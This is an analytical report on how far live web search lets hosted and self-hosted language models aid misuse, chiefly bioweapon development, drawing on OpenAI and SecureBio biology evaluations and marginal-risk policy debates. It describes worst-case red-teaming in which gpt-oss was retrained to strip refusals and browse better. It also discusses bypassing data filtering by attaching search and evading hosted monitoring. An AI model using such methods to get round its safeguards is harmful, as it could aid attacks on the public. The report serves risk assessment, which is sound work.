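# Web search and retrieval in AI misuse: hosted products compared with self-hosted models

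## How AI systems use search, and what has to be compared

A large language model is a program that learns to write text by training on a very large body of documents. Most people use a hosted product, a model that its developer runs and offers through an app or a programming interface, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Others, called self-hosted users, take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and run it on hardware they own or rent. Hosted products come with live web search, but self-hosted users have to add it themselves.

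The difference matters for misuse, such as using AI to help make a weapon, break into a computer network or track down a victim. If much of the help comes from search, and search is hard to add, an open-weight model is a good deal less dangerous than a hosted product of the same quality. If most of the help comes from what the model already knows, or if any competent user can add search in an afternoon, the lack of built-in search provides very little protection. How much search helps is a separate question from how hard it is to add, as the mechanics of search show.

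### Stored knowledge and retrieval

A model's stored knowledge is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. It ends at the knowledge cutoff, because developers stop collecting training text before they release the model. The gap between cutoff and release is now short for hosted products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released on September 1. The gap can be much longer for open-weight models. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of June 2024, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A downloaded copy does not update itself, so by December 2026 its stored knowledge is about two and a half years out of date.

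A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what it knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a large set of models, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for the dates at which the average grade dropped. Grok-4, from xAI, scored about 1.7 until late 2024, close to its stated cutoff. gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.72 on events before September 2023 and 0.19 on later ones, so its reliable knowledge of the news ended most of a year before its stated cutoff. It declined to answer only about a third of the later questions and guessed at many of the rest. Scores also varied with model size. The smallest Gemma 3 model tested, from Google, averaged 0.36 on events within its own training period, compared with 1.11 for a version nearly seven times larger.

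The training text partly explains such mismatches. *Dated Data* (2024) traced them to web archives that contain many old copies of pages, so a model may know last year's version of a document better than this year's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model can also know of events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, and recommends using the model's release date as the only safe upper limit on its knowledge.

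Search matters little for old facts that a model already knows, such as undergraduate chemistry. It matters more for facts newer than the model's training text, such as a software flaw disclosed last week or the street a person recently moved to. Models also lack some other facts, either because they are too obscure to retain or because the developer removed them on purpose. OpenAI, for example, filtered the gpt-oss training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

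Retrieval can, in principle, fill all these kinds of gaps. A retrieval system finds documents outside the model and places their text in the model's input, next to the user's question. The model processes this text much as it would text the user had pasted in. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the text has no effect on later conversations unless it is supplied again.

### One search, step by step

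Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for programmers, gives the example of a user asking for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes a line announcing a search, then a short query. It has no internet connection of its own, so it writes the query in an agreed format that the surrounding software recognizes as a search request. Anthropic's servers send the query to an index, a stored catalog of web pages, and get back the address, title, date and content of each result. The software adds this material to the model's input, and the model writes its answer (April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan) with a link to the Wikipedia article it came from.

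The whole exchange used 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. When a model searches, most of its input is search results.

A large model very probably knows Shannon's birth date already. According to Anthropic's guidance, Claude answers directly when a request draws on established facts, and searches when the information is current, changing or outside its training data. So a record showing that a model searched is weak evidence that searching helped. The test is to ask the same model the same question with search switched off.

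Many search systems return only titles, addresses and short excerpts, so the model has to open a page to read more. OpenAI lists three actions for its hosted tool: searching, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. *RIVO* (2026) gave a small research model the same three. To answer why Mars looks red, an example question from OpenAI's *Web search* page, a model might write a query, get ten links, open the most promising one, find the paragraph on iron minerals, and answer. If the paragraph covers only half the question, the model searches again using a term it has just read.

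The number of search rounds varies widely. Microsoft distinguishes a quick mode, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool and answers from the top results, from "agentic" search, in which the model manages the process as it goes. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things. A model that repeatedly searches, reads and decides what to look for next is called a search agent, and doing this well takes skill. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its agent by reinforcement learning (graded trial and error) on tasks that required searching, clicking and scrolling through many websites. The resulting skill is stored in the model's parameters, which makes it somewhat harder to separate the model from its search, as discussed below.

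Search systems also differ in how much text they can pass to the model. OpenAI caps the input available to its search tool at 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take more. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let the model write a small program that discards irrelevant results before they reach its input. A "search system" therefore includes the software that trims and filters pages as well as the index, and two systems with the same index can give a model quite different material.

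### Who supplies which part

A hosted product supplies every part of the loop: the model, the software that runs the rounds, the index, the tools that fetch pages and convert them to plain text, and any controls the developer adds. For its deep research product, OpenAI described monitoring for abuse and a blocklist to protect personal data.

A self-hosted user starts with less than a hosted product provides, but still has some of the parts needed for search. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to call search and page-opening functions, so this behavior comes with the download. It also published "basic reference harnesses", simple versions of the surrounding software. The main missing part is the index. The gpt-oss browsing tool relies by default on an outside company, You.com, whose *OpenAI GPT OSS* page describes the service as providing search, page retrieval and text extraction. Self-hosted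 users can rent an index in this way through a search API, a service that returns results to a program, or they can forgo the live web and search a local collection of documents stored and indexed on their own machines.

A self-hosted model does not include the hosted product's controls. OpenAI notes in the model card that some developers will need to add safeguards to replicate the protections built into its products. A business might add them, but someone intent on harm has no reason to.

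Researchers swap these parts routinely. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran the same agent set-up with a local collection of 100,195 documents for one test and with commercial web search for the others. *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking assistants, changed the model and kept the tools fixed. It gave each model it ran in its own set-up the same search and page-reading tools, with at most 30 uses. Search is therefore a separate component, and one can ask how much it contributes.

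### Uplift, and what a person could do anyway

The usual measure of harm from AI assistance is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the alternatives already available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, quotes a definition that measures human performance "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)".

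Studies need a comparison group because a raw success rate misleads. If 50 of 100 people can complete a task using a search engine and a library, and 52 of 100 can complete it with an AI model as well, a study that tested only the second group would report that over half succeeded with AI, even though the AI accounts for only two of those successes. The comparison is especially important for search, since anything a model finds on the open web was already there. An AI system may add speed, or find and combine things that the person would have missed, and only a comparison group can show how much that helps. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early study of this design, in which some participants used AI and others used only the internet.

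The choice of baseline can decide the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI staff assessed the release of gpt-oss, gave more weight to a comparison with models that people could already use. A new open-weight model might offer much more than the tools of 2021 but almost nothing beyond existing models. Comparison with existing models is better suited to judging what one more release changes, while the 2021 baseline is better suited to judging how dangerous the world has become.

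*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents different uses of the term "uplift". The research organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human participants involved. Here, uplift refers to human performance, while a browsing gain is the change in one model's score when search is switched on and all else stays fixed. Wallace and colleagues write that browsing substantially improves scores on biology-risk tests, but that could be true even if a novice at a laboratory bench does no better than before.

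### Splitting the gap between hosted and self-hosted

Suppose a hosted product outscores a self-hosted model on some test. How much of the gap is due to search? Let S(m, r) be the score of model m with search system r. Write H and R for the hosted model and its search, and O and r for the open-weight model and the search its user has added. Then

S(H,R) − S(O,r) = [S(H,R) − S(H,r)] + [S(H,r) − S(O,r)]

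The term S(H,r), the hosted model running on the self-hosted user's search, is subtracted once and added once, so the equation always holds. The first bracket changes only the search, so it measures the advantage of better search. The second changes only the model, so it measures the advantage of a better model.

The numbers in this table are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| | No search | Self-hosted search (r) | Hosted search (R) |
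|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (H) | 58 | 68 | 70 |
| Open-weight model (O) | 45 | 60 | 61 |

The hosted product scores 70 and the self-hosted system 60, a gap of 10 points. When the hosted model uses the self-hosted user's search, its score falls by 2 points to 68, so the other 8 points of the gap come from the model.

Search matters a great deal in this example. The open-weight model gains 15 points from having it, and without it the gap would be 25. But it matters little whether the search is hosted, because the self-hosted user has something nearly as good. A study that reports a large gain from browsing therefore doesn't show whether hosted products have an advantage, since that depends on what search the self-hosted user can get.

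The split has a weakness, which is that it depends on the order of the steps. One could instead give the open-weight model the hosted search first and change the model afterwards:

S(H,R) − S(O,r) = [S(O,R) − S(O,r)] + [S(H,R) − S(O,R)]

With the figures in the table, better search is now worth 1 point and the better model 9, which still adds up to 10. The two answers differ because the better model makes better use of the better search, perhaps by writing sharper queries or by noticing which of ten results deserves a closer look, and that extra point can't be credited to either one alone. The difference can also go in the other direction. If the open-weight model scored 66 with hosted search, because good results made up for what it did not know, then search would account for 6 of the 10 points in this order and 2 in the first. Averaging the two orders gives a single figure, but that figure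 doesn't correspond to any change someone could actually make.

It seems better to pick the order that fits the question. S(O,R) − S(O,r) measures what a self-hosted user would gain from search as good as a hosted product's, and S(H,R) − S(H,r) measures what the hosted product would lose with ordinary search.

Few studies test every combination of model and search access. *GISA* compares models using the same search setup, while a test with browsing on and off measures how much browsing helps one model. Comparisons between finished systems usually change several things at once. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse for biology questions but did not give the other open-weight models the same training or tools. They acknowledge that their results therefore underestimate the worst those models could do.

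Refusals can distort the scores too. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't measure its knowledge or its ability to find information. A comparison of search systems is informative only if the models in both systems attempt the task.

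## Three views of what hosted search adds to misuse

Few people have written directly about how much a hosted product's search adds to misuse. Most of the relevant arguments come from related debates about whether companies should release open-weight models, how to test models for biological risk, and how to train a model to search. These arguments suggest three positions. The first is that search gives hosted products a real advantage over self-hosted models, so safeguards on hosted products limit access to something useful. The second is that search is widely available, and a determined user can add it to any open-weight model. The third is that search matters little in either setting, because the information is already public or because people lack something other than information.

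Someone could hold different views for different harms and think, for example, that search matters a lot for tracking down a victim but very little for making a weapon.

### Search as an advantage of hosted products

The case for a hosted advantage starts with OpenAI's finding that browsing produces large gains on biology-risk tests. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss for biology and attributed most of its improvement to the browsing tool and to training that removed its refusals.

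OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports findings from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk. Eight SecureBio staff members tried ChatGPT agent, a hosted search agent that can also operate a web browser and run code. It did about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that gained little from retrieving and analyzing several sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. SecureBio judged that this ability brought "some qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. That is a stronger claim than saying the agent looks things up faster. But the agent also differed from o3 in its training and other tools, so the judgment applies to the whole product and doesn't measure how much browsing added.

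Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio drew a conclusion about self-hosted users, so the rest of this argument is a reconstruction. If the new capability comes from combining many sources, and hosted products do this best, anyone who wants the capability has to go through a company that can monitor them and refuse requests. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, says that a company hosting its own model can monitor use and add safeguards that users can't remove by retraining the model. The explainer is about models in general, but the same reasoning applies to search. For example, OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent scan the model's calls to outside tools as well as the user's messages.

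*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests a larger role for hosted search. The researchers trained models on text after filtering out material related to biological weapons. In a footnote, they suggest that a company could host one such model for all users and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, only when a trusted user is asking. This works only on a hosted product, since self-hosted users can attach any database they like, and only for knowledge that is hard to find on the open web.

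The main weakness of this position is that neither OpenAI nor SecureBio compared hosted search with the search a self-hosted user can get.

### Search as a commodity

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on an assessment that did not treat the lack of built-in search as a protection. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would add search and train the model to use it better, so they did both. The resulting model scored about the same as o3 on average in SecureBio's tests and mostly below it in OpenAI's own. They also looked for an existing product that combined an open-weight model with search, and settled on Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search agent that public statements implied was built on DeepSeek R1.

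The gpt-oss assessment assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. That budget was for further training, and gpt-oss could already browse before any of it, so the sum is not evidence against treating search as a commodity. The assessment therefore shows what a well-funded group could do, but it is little evidence of what a novice could do by connecting the released model to an ordinary search service.

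Cheaper experiments are more informative about ordinary users. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small open-weight models a DuckDuckGo search tool and tested them on French trivia. Accuracy rose from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 51% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B. So even small models can gain a lot from ordinary search, although how much depends heavily on the model. The paper suggests that Qwen may have written better queries.

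A test on nuclear fusion comes closer to comparing hosted and self-hosted systems. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.4 on the same 250 questions, first using stored knowledge alone and then with evidence from each of two retrieval systems.

| | Stored knowledge only | First retrieval system | Second retrieval system |
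|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

Retrieval cut the gap between the models from 28.5 points to about 15. Which system supplied the evidence made almost no difference. For Gemma 4, results with the two systems were less than a point apart, well within the margin of error. Both findings fit the commodity view, because the open-weight model gained a lot from having some retrieval system, and the remaining gap came from the model. However, the study did not test the search built into OpenAI's own products, which might have done better than either system.

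Researchers who study retrieval often do without the live web. *Search From the Start* (2026) inserted search queries into the training text of small models and supplied the results from a local index. With search, these models beat open-weight models that had no search but were trained with orders of magnitude more computing power. The paper is about how models learn to search, not about misuse, so counting it as support for the commodity view is again a reconstruction.

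The advantage of hosted search could also be real but temporary. Skill at searching is stored in a model's parameters, so it spreads when developers release better open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If search skill follows the same pattern, hosted products would keep their lead in it for about that long. This estimate doesn't apply to the search index, because downloading a better model doesn't give the user a better index of the web.

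### The comparison with search engines

The idea that search matters little predates most search agents. It comes from a 2024 debate about open-weight models, in which the main term was marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. An earlier policy brief by several of the same researchers, summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), had urged policymakers to think in these terms.

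Kapoor and colleagues gave an example from biology. One study had found that open models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and other researchers replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought that people reached opposite conclusions because they had not said what they were comparing the models with. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should identify the threat and the people behind it, establish the existing risk and defenses, and only then look for added risk. It should also consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state its assumptions. They checked seven published analyses against this list and found six incomplete.

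The framework does not always favor open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, but considerable for sexual images made without consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a specific person, which was much harder for non-experts with older tools. Web search cannot replace a model tuned in this way.

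The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the marginal-risk approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models. The report's *Background* chapter excludes from marginal risk any risk that exists equally with other products, "such as Internet search engines". Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and many others had asked for a marginal-risk analysis in public comments, and GitHub mentioned books and internet search as baselines. NTIA concluded in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights.

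The report's factual basis is now dated. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter states that no model then available, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks beyond what internet sources already offered, although elsewhere it calls the comparison with search engines unclear. It also warned that models much better at multi-step reasoning might change this. A year later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" level of biological capability as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

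Comparing each new model with what already exists can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If every open-weight release is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, each can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem with their own reasoning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. NTIA similarly cautions that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

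The useful comparison is now between a person who searches the web and a person whose AI model searches for them. In 2024 it was natural to treat a language model and a search engine as alternatives, but a search agent uses the search engine. Both people have internet access, so pointing out that the information is online no longer settles how much the AI model adds to misuse.

### Could a person just search directly?

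O'Brien and colleagues applied the older argument to models with search. Their filtered models knew little about the dangerous topics but could still answer questions when given text containing the answer, so an attacker might get around the filtering by attaching a search tool. They reply in a footnote that language models would probably offer limited uplift here, because a person could use the search tool directly.

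This argument seems right for simple lookups. If the first search result contains the one fact a person needs, having a model read it out saves only a few seconds. The argument is also strongest for the models it was originally about, which were small and contributed little knowledge of their own. It was a hedged aside about those models and wasn't offered as a general theory of search.

As a general claim, it leaves out the work of turning a search into an answer. Someone has to choose the search terms, pick the relevant document from the results, notice when sources conflict and work out how the pieces fit together. A test by O'Brien and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They had an AI model write questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make them hard for non-experts to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. In the version that supplied the texts,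 the researchers had already chosen the right abstract for each question, which a person searching alone would have to find.

Casper and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, note that experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field. If so, an expert and a novice with the same search tool do not have the same access to information, and a model that searches like an expert could give the novice some of the access they lack. Casper and colleagues expect that more knowledgeable models also search better, but to their knowledge nobody has tested this directly in large models.

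Modest improvements in finding information can matter a lot when a task has several parts. Suppose a project depends on five facts, and a person searching alone has a 70% chance of finding and recognizing each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a search agent raises the chance for each fact to 90%, the total rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out repeat searches by a person who notices a gap, which would narrow the difference.

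The model's errors reduce its advantage. Seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it also gave them incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A novice would struggle to catch such mistakes, whether they come from a web page or a model's summary of one.

Uplift depends on what people manage to do in practice, although the footnote is correct that a person could in principle find whatever a search tool finds.

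### Could something other than information be the limit?

Another reason to think search matters little is that a lack of information may not be what stops people. Ho and Berg (2025) describe this view without holding it in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They reviewed eight AI companies' biological-risk tests and asked whether the results would persuade the people most skeptical that language models could help someone make a biological weapon.

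The skeptics have two main objections. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge. The second is that it requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Most of the companies' tests consisted of written questions, which can't measure physical skills and barely address access to a laboratory. If these are the real limits, better search adds little to the danger, and safeguards on hosted search do little to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks.

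Ho and Berg doubt both objections. Expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could succeed with AI, but that nobody can rule it out. They think that answering the skeptics will probably require trials in which people do the laboratory work.

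Even if the skeptics are right about novices, search could still help people who have the physical skills but lack the information. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience.

The objection also applies only to weapons that someone has to make in a laboratory. A person looking for a victim's address or a flaw in a company's software can do the whole job at a keyboard, so the objection gives no reason to dismiss the role of search in those harms.

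### The facts that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on how much browsing helps and on which tasks. Results on harmless subjects vary widely. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested small commercial models on shipping rules and found that search added an average of 25 points on questions that required looking up a list entry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points on the same questions, while its cost rose 538-fold. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four hosted models estimated statistics on subjects such as health and personality, and search made their estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet's typical error rose by 140%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, improved, and there were too few questions to rule out chance.

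Together with the fusion test, these results suggest that search helps most where a model's stored knowledge is poor. If the same is true of harmful tasks, weaker open-weight models would gain more from search than the best hosted ones, which would count against the view that search is mainly an advantage of hosted products. SecureBio's judgment suggests an exception, since even a strong model may not know things that a person can learn only by combining several obscure papers.

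A model that performs better with browsing does not necessarily provide uplift to a person who can already search. A model that gains nothing from search could still provide uplift, because it may already have enough knowledge to help.

The commodity view depends on whether self-hosted search is as good as hosted search and whether open-weight models use search as effectively as hosted models do. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) gave the hosted GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B the same tool for searching research papers and asked them to predict models' scores on various tests. GPT-5 made about three searches on average, and its error fell from 14.7 to 14.0. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search, and its error rose from 19.6 to 20.8. Both models date from 2025, and developers have since put more effort into training open-weight models to search.

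Finally, the advantage hosted products have in search protects people only if the company running the search can recognize and stop misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work. If a malicious user can easily get past a hosted product's monitoring, that user gains more from a product with better search.

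## Biology: what browsing adds to models that know the subject and to models that do not

The tests on trivia, shipping rules and fusion suggest that search helps a model most where its stored knowledge is poor. Biology allows a closer look because OpenAI has published scores for the same model with browsing on and off, and O'Brien and colleagues built models that had learned very little weapons-relevant biology.

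### One model with browsing on and off

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a search agent built on an early version of its o3 model. Before the release, OpenAI tested the agent on written biology questions with and without browsing. Both tests used the same model, so the difference in scores comes from browsing.

| Test | What the model has to do | Gain from browsing | Were the questions public? |
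|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix a laboratory procedure that contains a serious error | 1 point (27% to 28%) | Partly: OpenAI rewrote published questions |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshoot laboratory procedures in short answers | 2 points | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 4 points (68% to 72%) | No |
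| WMDP biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 3 points (87% to 90%) | Yes |

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a gain of one percentage point is about one more correct answer. The model had plenty of room to improve. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience scored a median of 42% on the same test. BioLP-Bench is similar but larger, with 800 questions built from 11 procedures. OpenAI also used the 1,520 biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

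Contamination can make browsing look more useful than it is, because a model with web access can look up the answer to a published question instead of working it out. In OpenAI's hacking tests, leaked solutions accounted for most of the apparent gain, as the next section explains. The biology gains were small even where the questions were public, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model was not finding answers online. The real gain on those tests was probably no larger than the 2 or 3 points measured, since that figure includes any help from leaks.

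A gain of 3 points means more for a model that already scores 87% than for one that scores 27%. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the number of points still available:

share of errors fixed = (score with browsing − score without) / (100 − score without)

By this measure, browsing fixed 3/13 (about 23%) of the remaining errors on WMDP, a test of facts, 4/32 (about 13%) on tacit knowledge, and 1/73 (about 1%) on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting. The exact shares are unreliable because the scores are rounded and WMDP may be contaminated, but the contrast between WMDP and ProtocolQA is large.

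The contrast also makes sense. Most facts in biology are published somewhere, but someone trying to work out why an experiment failed has to reason from the result back to the cause, and there may be no document describing that particular failure.

The gain on tacit knowledge is more surprising, because biologists wrote those questions so that the answers would be hard to find. Some require knowing people in the field, and others require having tried the procedure. Perhaps related material online helped the model rule out a few wrong options. Chance may also have contributed. OpenAI warns that its margins of error, which it calculates by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions, can understate the uncertainty on small tests.

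Browsing seems to have helped more on a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested ChatGPT agent. The questions combine images and text and deal with practical laboratory problems. A version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62% with browsing. The questions had not been published, and OpenAI wrote that browsing helped because the model found useful information online. The score was 21 points higher than that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but that difference reflects both browsing and a much better model. Five months later, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent with browsing did no better on these questions than earlier models had.

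### Why OpenAI later called the gain substantial

These gains of 1 to 4 points are hard to reconcile with the August 2025 statement by Wallace and colleagues that browsing "substantially improves" scores on biology-risk tests. They based that statement on OpenAI's announcement of deep research and its system card for o3 and o4-mini.

Wallace and colleagues built a worst-case version of gpt-oss by further training a near-final copy of the model with reinforcement learning on biology questions and browsing tasks, with a web browser available during training. They ran it on eight tests, four they chose themselves and four supplied by SecureBio.

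Three of the four tests were ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge questions, and a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, was new. Experts wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then wrote three questions about errors in each. This makes the answers very hard to find by browsing.

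The improvement came from removing refusals as well as from browsing, and the long-form questions show how much refusals alone can matter. The released gpt-oss scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Browsing may have contributed little to this gain. When OpenAI put the same kind of questions to deep research in February, the version with safety training refused to answer, and the research version scored above 20% in every category with browsing switched off.

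Some of the earlier evidence that browsing helps was also contaminated. The o3 and o4-mini system card reported that o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing, which would have put it level with the median expert. OpenAI reported a lower score in July 2025, after doing more to stop the model from finding answers online.

The two sets of results also come from different models. gpt-oss is smaller than OpenAI's leading hosted models, and OpenAI had removed some biology from gpt-oss's training text, so it may have had more to gain from looking things up, as Gemma 4 did in the fusion test. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to browse better, so the difference before and after training reflects skill at searching as well as access to search, and is not strictly a browsing gain.

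For a strong hosted model of early 2025, most comparisons of the same model with and without browsing show a small effect on biology scores. These comparisons are better evidence about such a model than the general claim that browsing substantially improves scores, though that claim may well be true of some tests and some models.

These tests may understate the value of browsing to a real user. During the ProtocolQA test, Wallace and colleagues blocked certain websites, including one that hosts published laboratory procedures, because a model could find the original version there and spot the planted error by comparing the two. Blocking these sites made the score a better measure of reasoning, but it left out a way that search helps real users, who could look up the original procedure if their laboratory notes contained a copying mistake.

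Even with browsing and extra training, gpt-oss did not reach the expert baseline at finding errors in procedures. Running the model several times and taking its most common answer did not help on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting questions. This suggests that the remaining errors were not random, since voting would tend to correct random errors.

### Questions that need a literature search

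In July 2025, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent to find questions on which search would matter. Its staff manually gave the agent some questions that o3 usually got wrong and some that o3 always got right.

The agent was given 15 hard questions and 10 easy ones in a test of practical virology. Like o3, it answered the easy questions and failed the hard ones. A much more capable search agent therefore made no visible difference on troubleshooting questions that a strong model could not answer.

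The result was different for World-Class Biology, a set of questions written by very experienced biologists about things few scientists know. SecureBio picked ten whose answers appear in only one publication or have to be put together from a particular group of papers, so that answering them depends mainly on a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

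Ten questions is a tiny sample. If the agent had had the same 15% chance as o3 on every question, it would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio also chose the questions partly because o3 did badly on them, and a model will often do a little better on another try at questions chosen that way. The result is good evidence that such questions exist, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

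It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from search, since the agent differed from o3 in its training and other tools. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two other sets of questions, the product changed and began to answer after a single short burst of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and other steps. It then scored below o3. This was not a controlled comparison, because the questions were different, but it is weak evidence that the agent's advantage depended on long chains of searching and reading.

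Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made information from obscure publications easier to reach. In February, outside biosecurity experts had told OpenAI they thought deep research went beyond an earlier model, o1, by connecting separate sources of biological knowledge. Neither group measured how often these improvements led to a correct answer that a person searching alone would have missed.

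### Stronger models in 2026

Models' stored knowledge of biology has improved a great deal since those tests. When SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the newer one scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than any human expert who had taken it. It also beat the experts on tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. On World-Class Biology, which had grown to 96 questions, it scored 53%, and the only expert to do better had answered two questions.

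SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of 68% on World-Class Biology for the next OpenAI model. The score stayed about the same when SecureBio ran the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. These scores are for whole systems, so they don't show how much browsing helped or whether a model remembered an obscure paper or found it by searching. But as a model's stored knowledge approaches or passes that of specialists, looking up facts could help on fewer questions.

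More training on biology can still help a strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences, available only to approved organizations. On a private set of questions about real laboratory work, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This 7.4-point gain is larger than any of the four browsing gains in the table above. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but additional training seems to help more than search on practical laboratory questions.

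Newer assessments often give models search as one of several tools, which makes its contribution harder to isolate. In one test for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI gave the model a computer and a browser and asked it to pick the one working protein out of five very similar candidates. SecureBio's protein-design test of GPT-5.5 combined web search with code and specialized biology software. A high score on either test shows what the full system can do, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model, but it gives little indication of how much worse the same model would do without search.

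### Separating finding from reading

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 tasks from ordinary biology research, comes closer to separating the steps. It tested leading models with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution, and the benefit from the tools varied from one model to another.

The questions about figures in scientific papers show how such a test can work. Each comes in three versions. In the easiest, the model receives an image of the figure. In another, it receives the whole paper and has to find the right figure. In the hardest, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. Better search should help a model that does well with the image but badly when it has to find the paper, but it will make no difference if the model can't read the figure even when given the image.

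Other parts of the benchmark are designed to require retrieval. Experts wrote 86 questions about 43 scientific data sources, aiming for details so specific that a model would be unlikely to know them from training, however much general biology it knew. An earlier version of these questions, published in 2024, was among the hardest parts of the original benchmark because models then had little access to search tools.

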